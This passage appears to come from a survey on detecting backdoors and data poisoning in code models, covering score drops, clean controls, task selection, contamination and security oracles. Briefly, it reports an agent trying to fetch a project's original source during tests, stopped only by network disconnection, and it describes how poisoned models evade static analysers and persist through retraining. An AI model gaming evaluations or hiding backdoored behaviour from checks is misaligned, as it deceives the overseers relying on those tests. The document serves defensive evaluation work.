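Whether the poison caused the fall is much less clear. Tran and colleagues report no scores, in the main text or appendices, for a version trained without poison. They trained every version on about 100,000 ordinary scripts before introducing any poison. A HumanEval score from that point would have shown how much of the fall had already happened.

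All five versions lost between 6 and 10 points on MBPP, although they had learned different weaknesses. We would expect similar losses if the training they had in common caused most of the drop. But five poisons of similar strength might also lower scores by similar amounts, so the losses don't show which explanation is right.

The size of the fall is also a poor guide to how well the poison worked. The SQL injection version lost the most on HumanEval and had the lowest attack success rate. The cross-site scripting version lost only 2.5 points, yet it wrote insecure code for 94% of the prompts that contained the trigger.

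### How much harmless training can cost

A model that trains on a narrow set of examples may lose skills that the examples don't exercise, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In *FunReason*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model to call functions, which means choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. Standard fine-tuning on data that nobody had tampered with made the model better at this task but lowered its HumanEval score from 86.6% to 47.0%, or 65 fewer problems solved.

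*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) reports a case closer to ordinary business use, in which researchers fine-tuned six code models on a company's own C++ code. The average share of lines the models completed exactly as the company's programmers had written them rose from 24.8% to 44.2%, while the average HumanEval score fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code could easily see a similar fall and suspect sabotage.

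Harmless training can also leave test scores almost unchanged. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained to write programs in FORM, a language for algebraic calculations, solved one fewer HumanEval problem than before.

| Model | Harmless training | HumanEval before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | FORM programs | 63.4% | 62.8% | −0.6 |
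| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Company code | 31.1% | 29.3% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Company code | 52.4% | 47.6% | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Company code | 26.8% | 18.3% | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Company code | 49.4% | 40.9% | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Company code | 62.2% | 45.7% | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Company code | 46.3% | 22.0% | −24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | Function calls | 86.6% | 47.0% | −39.6 |

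All five HumanEval falls in Tran and colleagues' study lie well inside this range. The size of the fall is also hard to predict. Among the six models trained on company code, the same data lowered one model's score by 1.8 points and lowered the score of another model of about the same size by 24.4.

The training method also affects how far scores fall. Hao and colleagues' own method, which gives the short function call more weight relative to the long reasoning before it, kept the HumanEval score at 84.1%. The FORM paper attributes its small loss to a technique that trains only 0.5% as many parameters as the model contains. Tran and colleagues used LoRA, a technique of the same general kind, and their models still lost several points, so such techniques do not guarantee a small loss.

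Training meant to make code safer can also lower the score. Tran and colleagues tried SVEN, a defence that steers a model towards secure code by adding a learned prefix to its input. On a clean model, it reduced pass@1 from 78.5% to 66.6%, a slightly larger drop than in any of the five poisoned versions.

### Coding agents that ran out of time

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into two small open models that work as coding agents, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They measured ordinary performance on SWE-bench Verified and TerminalBench-Lite. The latter is related to Terminal-Bench but easier, so small models can score well above zero on it. They then trained the backdoored models further on ordinary tasks and tested them again.

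In the table, the figures in brackets leave out runs that exceeded the time limit. The last column gives the scores at the end of the further training.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Backdoored | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% (42.8%) | 24.1% (37.9%) | 35.6% (58.4%) |
| 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% (51.8%) | 38.1% (49.7%) | 40.9% (51.1%) |
| 9B | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% (51.3%) | 35.8% (50.5%) | 36.5% (57.8%) |
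| 9B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% (59.2%) | 47.4% (56.9%) | 47.3% (57.9%) |

All four scores fell by 4.8 to 6.9 points when the researchers added the backdoor. TerminalBench-Lite has only 100 tasks, so neither of its falls would be significant alone, but chance is unlikely to explain all four together.

Much of the loss came from runs that timed out. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model timed out 46 times before the change and 92 times after it. If the extra 46 runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, they account for about 5 of the 6.9 points lost. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models learned to reason at greater length from the larger model that wrote their training examples. If so, clean examples from that larger model would also have slowed them down.

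Testing before and after poisoning doesn't show that the attack caused the loss, because the models were also fine-tuned between the two tests. The researchers write that it does, but they cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, roughly the size of the loss they report.

The earlier work, *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), includes the same 9B model and nearly the same benchmark. Clean fine-tuning lowered the model's score on TerminalBench-Lite from 41.9% to 35.5%, while the score of Syros and colleagues' backdoored version fell from 40.9% to 35.8%. The two studies used different training examples and different software to run the agent, so the match is partly luck. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the backdoor lowered the score any further than fine-tuning alone.

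The five-point figure is not a general rule, however. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the standard errors were 2.7 and 4.5 points, so the 6.4-point fall could be due to chance. Training on a larger clean dataset lowered the score further, to 31.3%, which is harder to attribute to chance. But neither dataset made a clear difference on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and an older, weaker model, Qwen3-8B, improved on both benchmarks after the same training.

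Syros and colleagues conclude that further training recovers most or all of the lost performance. This holds for the 4B model, which regained more than it had lost on TerminalBench-Lite and 2.8 of the 4.8 points it had lost on SWE-bench Verified. But the 9B model regained only 0.7 of 5.1 points on TerminalBench-Lite and nothing on SWE-bench Verified.

Excluding the runs that timed out makes the 9B model's score much higher. But a model probably times out more often on hard tasks, so excluding those runs makes a slow model look better than it is. Someone using the agent under a time limit would get the lower score, which includes the timeouts.

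The 4B model's final score on TerminalBench-Lite (35.6%) was higher than the original model's (33.6%), but this comparison is also unequal. Ivison and colleagues gave the clean 4B model a much longer course of similar training, and its score rose to 54.3%. A clean model given the same short course might therefore have scored well above 35.6%.

The backdoor survived the further training. Afterward, the attack success rate was 96.2% for the 4B model, slightly higher than before, and 83.8% for the 9B model, almost unchanged. If a tester rejects a model for its low score and later receives an improved version, the better score is not a sign that the backdoor is gone.

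### Working code that lowers the score

One study did train a clean control and found a large fall in test scores. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, a tool for people who publish code but don't want companies to train models on it without permission. FunPoison adds short fragments that run but don't change the code's result. The code still works for people, but a model trained on it gets worse at programming.

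FunPoison is meant to lower pass@k, and nothing in its design teaches a model to write insecure code. The attacks discussed so far have the opposite aim. An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code would usually prefer its test scores to stay level, so that people adopt it.

Xiao and colleagues used the tool to alter 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its unit tests. Checking that training examples work is therefore not enough to show that they are good for training a model.

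To measure the effect on a model, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on 100,000 Java functions and tested it on a Java version of HumanEval.

| Training data | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| 10% of functions altered | 20% |
| 10% altered, with the fragments placed where they never run | 38% |

The model trained on the altered data scored 11 points lower than the original model and 18 points lower than the clean control. The second gap is larger because clean training improved the model. An 18-point difference on 164 problems is far larger than chance would explain. Two 7B models also scored 8 points lower than their controls, and on MBPP the 1.3B model scored 16%, compared with 41% for the control.

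The last row of the table shows a model trained on fragments from the same pool, but placed in branches of the program that never run. This model scored as well as the clean control, so training on the fragments was not enough by itself to lower the score. Xiao and colleagues argue that the fragments do damage when they are in the main path of the program. Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting every token in its examples, including the useless ones, so the model learns to insert similar fragments into its own programs. Of 435 programs that contained one recognisable kind of fragment, 415 failed their tests.

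Xiao and colleagues had a clean control, so they could attribute the fall to the altered examples with some confidence. But nobody could have told from the scores alone whether those examples taught the model to write insecure code, copy useless fragments or do something else.

### Separating insecure examples from fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not change in this way.

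The secure-code version makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code alone caused the change. In the educational version, the model still learns from insecure programs, but the context gives a legitimate reason for them. Its general behaviour didn't deteriorate, so the insecure programs alone can't explain the effect either, and the context must have mattered.

The same design would also work for comparing pass@k. If all three versions lost about five points, the likely cause would be fine-tuning itself, but if both insecure versions lost more than the secure one, the likely cause would be the insecure programs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* already covers two of the three versions, with secure and insecure models trained on Betley and colleagues' datasets.

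Tran and colleagues could have done something similar by training a clean control on the secure programs alone, since they had made a secure counterpart for each insecure example.

### How far a fall should raise suspicion

Suppose a tester downloads a fine-tuned model and finds that it scores at least five points lower on HumanEval than the original. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is poisoned change as follows:

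odds after the test = odds before × P(fall | poisoned) / P(fall | harmless training).

Three of Tran and colleagues' five poisoned versions lost at least five points, as did five of the eight harmlessly trained models in the earlier table. These results give rough estimates of 0.60 and 0.625 for the two probabilities, a ratio of 0.96. A tester who thought there was a 1% chance of poisoning before seeing such a drop should still put it at about 1% afterwards.

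The sample of models is small and not random. Researchers who study forgetting tend to publish cases in which it was bad, so harmless training probably causes large falls less often than the table suggests. If it did so only one time in five, the ratio would be 3, and a 1% chance of poisoning would become about 3%, which is still weak evidence. The experiments with clean controls in the previous section also showed that many attacks cause no fall, which would lower the ratio again.

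If a model scores lower than clean controls by more than the variation between training runs, this suggests that the suspect examples caused the fall. FunPoison shows why such a fall doesn't establish that the model writes insecure code. The examples might also have lowered the scores because they were faulty, badly formatted or unlike the benchmark tasks.

A model's security can also get worse without any poison or any fall in its score. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text that contained no code. The models then wrote vulnerable programs more often, while their functional correctness stayed level or improved. A tester who looked only for falling scores would have passed these models, even though a rise in vulnerabilities doesn't by itself show that someone poisoned a model.

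An unexplained fall is still a good reason to look more closely, starting with the failed programs. Many timeouts suggest that the model has become slower, as Syros and colleagues' agents did. Answers in the wrong format suggest that the training examples had a different layout from the benchmark. Odd fragments that recur in unrelated programs suggest that the model copied them from its training data, and the source of that data is worth tracing. The programs that passed need checking too, because a poisoned model's insecure programs may well pass the tests.

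## Choosing tasks on which the change could appear

A poisoned model writes its insecure code only when a task gives it the opportunity, and most tasks in functional benchmarks don't. Peng and colleagues point out that these tasks rarely involve handling files, starting other programs or processing sensitive data, so even a model prone to writing insecure code can hardly produce a vulnerable solution.

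### How few benchmark tasks concern security

Nobody seems to have published a count of the security-relevant problems in HumanEval or MBPP. The nearest figure is for training data. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini list the weaknesses that might appear in solutions to a tenth of KodCode-V1, a collection of about 487,000 programming problems. It listed at least one weakness for 1,327 problems, about 2.7% of the sample. The weaknesses covered 78 CWE types, an average of about 17 problems per type if each problem is counted once. If HumanEval had the same mix, four or five of its 164 problems would be relevant to security, and probably none would be relevant to any given weakness. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o mini is a fairly weak judge and HumanEval has a larger share of puzzles.

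In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches written for the repository benchmark SWE-bench. Llama 3.3 added 135 across about 21,000 issues, so it added one in at most 0.6% of them. On the 2,294 issues of the test set, GPT-5.4 nano added three, and the projects' own developers had added two. The OpenHands agent added 44, all in 11 issues. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers considered a file only if at least two of three analysis tools flagged it, and then confirmed each finding by hand. The counts also include only flaws that occurred, whereas a tester would like to know how many issues allowed one. Even so, a poisoned model could work through most of SWE-bench without encountering its target pattern.

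### How ordinary tasks dilute the result

Let *f* be the share of tasks that contain the target pattern. On those tasks, the clean control has a vulnerability rate of *b* and the poisoned model a rate of *a*. If the two models behave alike on all other tasks, the overall vulnerability rate rises by

*f*(*a* − *b*).

With *f* = 0.02, *b* = 0.03 and *a* = 0.60, the rise is 1.1 percentage points. On a set of only tasks with the target pattern, it is 57 points.

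Suppose a test set has 500 tasks, ten of which contain the target pattern. On those ten, the poisoned model writes insecure code for six and the control for none. On the other 490, both models write insecure code for a fifth of the tasks. Over the whole set, the poisoned model produces about 104 insecure programs and the control about 98, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much more often than not. On the ten relevant tasks alone, a difference as large as six to none would arise by chance about 1% of the time (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.011). Combining all the tasks can hide the effect of poisoning, so a tester should report results separately for each weakness type.

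Splitting the results by type creates more chances for a false alarm. With 24 types, two identical models could easily differ significantly on one of them. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of types, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.002. Ten tasks per type are then too few for a broad search, because six insecure programs against none would no longer be significant. With 20 tasks per type, 12 against one would still be significant (p ≈ 0.0004).

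Benchmarks designed to test security can also have too few tasks on a particular weakness. Of the 150 vulnerabilities behind the tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 18 are path traversal and only one is missing authorization, so poisoning a model to leave out authorization checks would barely change its total score.

### Leaving room for the rate to rise

The formula also depends on *b*. If a clean model already writes insecure code on nearly every task, poison can't make its code much worse. This seriously limits hard security benchmarks. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* gave 450 tasks to six leading models, and the table shows how often their programs passed both the functional and the security tests.

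| Weakness family | Scenarios | Passed both kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The models succeeded on 2.4% of the tasks on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. Poisoning could therefore lower that figure by at most 2.4 points. Of the 450 tasks in the benchmark, there were 252 on which no model succeeded and only 19 on which all six did. Most of the tasks would therefore reveal nothing about poisoning in models like these, although the benchmark does show where current models fall short.

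A tester looking for poison needs easier tasks, which the clean control nearly always solves securely. The tester can find them by running the control on a large pool of tasks and keeping those it passes. Some of those passes will be luck, so the control needs a second run on the chosen tasks, and only that run should count in the comparison. Otherwise the control will look better than it is, and the suspect model will look worse by comparison.

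The tasks must also be within the model's ability, because a program that doesn't work is little evidence of how the model would have handled security. According to *RiskyPy* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B wrote working code for only about 5% of the tasks labelled easy in AutoBaxBench, a set of web-server tasks. The label is based on the number of functions the server must offer, which is a poor guide to what a small model can do.

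### Choosing weakness types when the target is unknown

The best guide to choosing tasks is the fine-tuning data, if the tester has it. The tester could use the same filter as Wang and colleagues, in which a language model reads each example and lists the weaknesses a solution might have. If the data contains 60 examples about encrypted connections and none about reading XML, the tester should spend more effort on encrypted connections. This helps only with poison from that dataset, and the base model may have been poisoned before fine-tuning.

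Someone who only downloaded the model can choose tasks based on how they plan to use it. For example, a company can search its own code for the operations that cause the most security problems, such as database queries, system commands, password storage and certificate checks, and write tasks that use the same libraries as its code. These tasks may miss the attacker's target, but a target that never comes up in the company's work does the company little harm.

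MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses are a sensible addition to either list. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* covers 21 of them, and the eight other benchmarks in its comparison cover 4 to 16. Such counts should be interpreted carefully because the CWE list is a hierarchy. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) describes its four levels, from broad "pillars" down to specific "variants", and *SALLM* (2023) notes that an older benchmark's count of 69 types is inflated because its labels come from inconsistent levels.

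Even the specific CWE entries are too broad for choosing tasks. CWE-78 covers `subprocess.call()`, `os.system()` and their equivalents in other languages, and a poisoned model might write insecure code with only one of them. It is safer to list requests under CWE headings, with each request naming a language, a library and an operation.

That list can run to hundreds of requests, but the first pass needs only a few programs for each. Suppose the tester generates five programs per request and follows up on any request that yields at least two insecure ones. If poison has raised the vulnerability rate for a request to 60%, this rule flags the request 91% of the time. If the rate is a clean 3%, the rule raises a false alarm less than 1% of the time, or about twice in 200 requests. The tester can then test the few flagged requests more thoroughly.

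*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also chooses tasks in rounds, but it picks those that make an agent's ability score more precise. The score is a single number from a statistical model, so it poorly describes a model with one narrow weakness, whose few unexpected failures would hardly change it. *SecProbe* can also build new tasks for a chosen weakness, which is more relevant here. In those tasks the agent has to find and repair flaws, so they would need rewriting to test what a model writes when it isn't asked to look for flaws.

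Some targets will remain uncovered. Luo and colleagues built tasks for 151 CWE types, compared with 88 in the next broadest collection they list, but MITRE's full list has hundreds more. A general list also can't easily cover rules specific to one application, such as which customers may see a record. Ordinary prompts won't reveal a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger.

### From a few lines to a whole repository

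In the shortest tests, the model continues a piece of code. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) finds insecure lines in open-source projects and uses the ten lines before each one as the prompt. This resembles how people use autocomplete and takes few resources, but a fragment often can't run and may not fully describe the task. When Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark's own analyser on its 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562, largely because the fragments had syntax errors or missing dependencies.

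Whole functions are better for comparing models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses CWEval because it argues that larger frameworks test an agent built around the model and so hide the model's own behaviour. A function is also quick to generate many times. But CWEval avoids outside libraries where it can, to keep its tasks self-contained, so a model poisoned to write `verify=False` with the `requests` library might never do so in such a test.

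Results for one size of task don't carry over reliably to another. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* turns each of its 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling a gap in existing code, writing a missing file, and building a larger part of a project from scratch. The best model produced working, secure code at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Models produced working, secure code no less often when they built a large part of a project than when they filled a gap, and some produced it more often. The researchers suggest that the code around a gap makes the model more likely to repeat the original flaw.

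Agent tasks most closely match the way many people now use these models, but they are slow, and the agent's tools and instructions affect the result. If the agent reviews its work before finishing, it may remove an insecure line that the model wrote. That result is useful for judging a product, but it makes the model itself look safer than it is. A reasonable plan is to test a wide range of requests for whole functions, then repeat the ones that produced suspicious code in the setting where people will use the model.

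### Keeping the surrounding code the same

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured how much a project's existing code affects what an agent adds to it. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions with identical instructions. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks in one version and lacked them in the other. The researchers then built each program and attacked it with an input known to exploit the original flaw.

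When the nearby code was secure, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs built successfully and withstood the attack, compared with 42% when it was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points. Nobody had poisoned these models, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's 49-point drop is almost as large as the 57-point rise in the poisoning example above. A tester who ran the suspect model in one project and the control in another could mistake the effect of the project for poisoning.

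The effect was smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 tasks where they built a new web application alongside unrelated ones, results with secure and insecure neighbouring applications differed by an average of 7.8 points. The effect also depended on the type of flaw, and was small and inconsistent when the neighbours' weaknesses couldn't arise in the new application.

Both models need the same files, instructions and tools. The instructions matter because telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the C and C++ tasks, while telling them to be careful with existing code narrowed it. An agent also chooses which files to read, so two models given identical projects may see different code. A tester can check the logs for this or put the same files into both prompts.

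The rate of vulnerable code has the most room to rise when the surrounding code is secure, because the clean control model seldom writes vulnerable code there. But a poisoned model might copy the safe pattern it sees and appear unpoisoned, so it is worth also running the same requests with no related code.

### Neutral and unpublished prompts

Prompts should not mention security. Poison changes what a model does by default, so a test that reminds the model to write secure code could suppress the poisoned behaviour and miss it. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of working, secure programs from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only 1.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

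Hints can be so subtle that Peng and colleagues exclude even variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe". Two prompts from the public LLMSecEval set, which Ji and colleagues used, show how wording can push a model toward insecure or secure code. One asks for a function that copies data into a 256-byte buffer and adds, "so there is plenty of room to copy the message", which may encourage the programmer to skip the length check. Another asks for an item from a list and specifies what to return if the position is out of range, which reveals the need for a bounds check.

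The size of the effect varies. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, words each task in insecure, neutral and secure ways, and reports vulnerability rates of 76.9%, 74.2% and 71.7%, respectively. These differences are small, but the effect still deserves attention because the change for GPT-5.6 Sol was 21 points.

The model may also have trained on public prompts. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that adding even part of a test set to the training data greatly inflated models' scores at detecting vulnerable code. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation, because models can memorise vulnerable code too. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This weakens the argument in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) that contamination has had little effect on its results because the best agent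 wrote correct and secure code only 23.8% of the time.

Contamination from pre-training matters less when the suspect model and its control share a base model, because it affects both. The greater danger is that a downloaded model was fine-tuned on data that included the public prompts with secure answers. It would then do well on those prompts even if it wrote insecure code elsewhere.

The best protection is to write new tasks and keep them private. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix flaws, published 100 tasks and withheld another 150. Agents should also have no internet access during the test. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs, and failed only because the researchers had disconnected the network.

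## Deciding whether a generated program is insecure

To calculate a vulnerability rate, a tester needs a security oracle, which is a way to decide whether a program is insecure. The usual oracles are exploit tests, static analysers, language-model judges and human reviewers, and they often disagree about the same program.

An oracle's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that it flags. Many papers instead report precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure. Precision depends on how common insecure programs are in the sample, so a precision measured on one model's programs may not hold for a model that writes more or fewer insecure ones.

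### Exploit tests

An exploit test runs the program on hostile input and checks whether the attack worked. A successful attack might read a file outside the permitted folder, retrieve extra rows from a database, or crash the program. False alarms should be rare, because a successful attack is direct evidence of a weakness. Missed weaknesses are the larger problem, because the test covers only the attacks that somebody prepared.

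In C and C++, a crash is a convenient sign of insecure code, because many weaknesses in these languages involve misuse of memory. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) uses crashes to test for vulnerabilities in 318 tasks from 27 projects, covering 15 CWE types. The inputs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source software on automatically generated inputs and records the ones that crash it. For each task, the researchers took a function that developers had once repaired, removed the code around the repair, and asked a model to fill the gap. They then compiled the whole project and ran it on the recorded input. They counted the model's code as vulnerable if the project crashed and as secure otherwise.

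The researchers also checked that every input crashed the project with the original faulty code and ran without crashing after the developers' repair, and they dropped any task that failed this check. Such tests take little effort to run but a lot of work to prepare. The 318 tasks, for example, were selected from a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities.

A crash test cannot detect weaknesses that don't cause a crash, such as injection, path traversal and missing authorisation (*P2Patch*, 2026). Even when a flaw can cause a crash, the test's one recorded input may not trigger it. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents' repairs of C and C++ flaws. Repairs by the three best agents passed more than 97% of the time on the original crashing input, but only 75% to 82% when the researchers added related inputs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability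 Repair* (2026) explains that a repair can block the recorded attack while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

The drop is probably smaller when a model writes new code, because it hasn't seen the crashing input and can't tailor its code to it. The *PatchBench* tasks were also unusually hard in this respect, since the researchers chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed.

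An attack can also fail because the program never ran properly. *P2Patch* therefore allows three results (reproduced, blocked and inconclusive) and does not treat a timeout or a failed build as evidence that the program blocked the attack. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without the inconclusive result. In that study, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash received warnings from a static analyser while it wrote web applications for BaxBench. The share of applications that the exploits broke fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The analyser had flagged a network setting that the task required, and without that setting the exploits could not reach the application.

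Counting every failure as insecure is no better. Llama 3.1 8B passed the security test on only 9.4% of SecRepoBench tasks, probably because much of its code didn't compile, so we can't conclude that the code for the other 90.6% was vulnerable.

### Static analysers

A static analyser examines code without running it. Bandit, which works only on Python, converts a program into a syntax tree and looks for risky calls. Semgrep compares the code with a set of patterns. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace data from a source, such as a web request, to a sensitive operation, such as a database command. These tools need little enough computation to run on every program a model writes, but many require complete code. Tran and colleagues, for example, merged each generated function with its prompt before running CodeQL.

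An analyser can miss a familiar flaw if the code around it takes an unexpected form. In *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) describe a program that passes part of a web request to `cPickle.loads`, a Python function that can run code hidden in the data it loads. Bandit flagged the program, but CodeQL did not, because it failed to track the data inside a `try`/`except` block, which Python uses to handle errors. Researchers have also shown that attackers can shape a poisoned model's output to avoid being flagged by such tools.

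*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Lunghi and colleagues compared Semgrep and Bandit with exploits on BaxBench, security tests on SecEvalPlus, and a language-model judge on RiskyPy. The table shows the results of both studies, with DeepSeek as the model for the three benchmarks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of insecure programs.

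| Analyser | Programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GPT-4o's Python programs | 34% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | GPT-4o's Python programs | 54% | about 31% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | BaxBench | 32% | 36% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | RiskyPy | 94% | 86% |

In the first study, Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs. It happened to raise about as many false alarms, so it flagged 40% of the programs, close to the 39% that the reviewers found vulnerable. Counting a flag from either tool would have caught 58% of the vulnerable programs, only slightly more than Semgrep caught alone.

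The SecEvalPlus figure is so low because many of the weaknesses it covers have no recognisable pattern in the code. Sensitivity is high on RiskyPy because its tasks were chosen to be ones that analysers flag, but the analysers flagged nearly as many secure programs as insecure ones. On BaxBench, a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an unflagged one.

Other measurements of CodeQL vary. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports an average recall of 28% and precision of 63%, close to Firouzi and Ghafari's results. A manual audit in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. The audit covered only flagged code, so it doesn't show how many flaws the tools missed.

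### Security claims tested again

Static analysers also don't check whether a program works, so a model can improve its security score by writing broken code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, investigated this problem in three methods for making models write safer programs: SVEN, which uses a learned prefix; SafeCoder, which fine-tunes the model on security examples; and PromSec, which repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt. The methods' developers had measured security mainly with static analysers and tested functionality separately.

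The researchers tested all three on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests for both functionality and security.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passed the joint tests | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio doesn't measure CodeQL's sensitivity, because it mixes insecure programs with broken ones. In one of their examples, PromSec's program treated a web request as a Python dictionary and stopped with an error. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified this unusable program as secure, and it may have had no vulnerability.

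The paper also reports a stricter score that requires a program to pass the joint tests and satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. This score should be no higher than the joint-test score alone, but it is higher for all three methods (7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%). This inconsistency makes the exact percentages doubtful, but the gap between CodeQL's verdicts and the joint tests is too large for it to explain.

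The researchers then reworded the prompts, for instance by reversing the security advice in comments or phrasing the comments as a student's questions. After this, only 1% to 5% of the programs passed the joint tests, but CodeQL still classified more than 99% of PromSec's programs as secure.

A poisoned model can look safer when its code doesn't compile. When Tran and colleagues applied SVEN to their poisoned models, the measured attack success rate dropped to about 20%. But the share of programs that compiled also dropped, from 99% to 53%, and they attribute the lower attack success rate mainly to this.

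### Language-model judges

A language model can read a program and decide whether it is secure, but GPT-4o's verdict on the PromSec program shows the limits of judging from the code alone. DualGauge, built by Patir and colleagues, also uses evidence from running the program. One model works out how to start the program and runs it in an isolated container on each hostile input. This model may install missing libraries or correct the launch script, but it may not change the program itself. A second model then judges the program using its code, its output, a record of the lines that ran, and a description of the expected secure behaviour.

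Each security test specifies one attack and the outcome that the attack must not achieve. A program can pass by either rejecting a dangerous file path or converting it to a safe one. The judge therefore answers a fairly narrow question, which may be why GPT-5 nano, a small model, agreed with people about as well as two much stronger models did.

GPT-5 nano got 36 of the 307 human-labelled verdicts wrong. It passed 16 results that people had failed and failed 20 that people had passed, about 12% of each group. Half of the 307 verdicts concerned functional tests, most of which need only a comparison with the expected output. GPT-5 nano was slightly less accurate on security alone, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.875, compared with 0.895 overall. It wrongly passed about 10% of failing results for code from GPT models and about 20% for code from other models.

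The judge's errors also varied by weakness. Only five labelled cases tested for SQL injection, and the published precision and recall imply that two were insecure and the judge passed both. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, but a tester who suspects this weakness should check the judge's verdicts by hand.

Patir and colleagues simulated the judge's errors at the measured rates and found that the best model kept first place in at least 98.7% of the simulations. This supports using the judge to rank models across all 307 tasks. But a test for poisoning may depend on a single type of weakness, and the judge could be much less accurate on that type than on average.

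Running and judging all the tasks for one model in one language cost about $6.24 and took around 50 minutes, with 50 tasks running in parallel. At that price, a tester can afford to judge several programs per task.

### Human review

People can assess fragments that won't compile or run, as Cotroneo and colleagues did. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the large vulnerability backlogs that software projects now face.

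Experts can disagree widely when the question is broad. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, whether each of 50 programs contained an exploitable vulnerability. They agreed on only 33. The first engineer considered 30 programs secure and the second considered 17 secure. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, it was the first who considered the program secure. A language-model judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the engineers agreed with each other on 66%.

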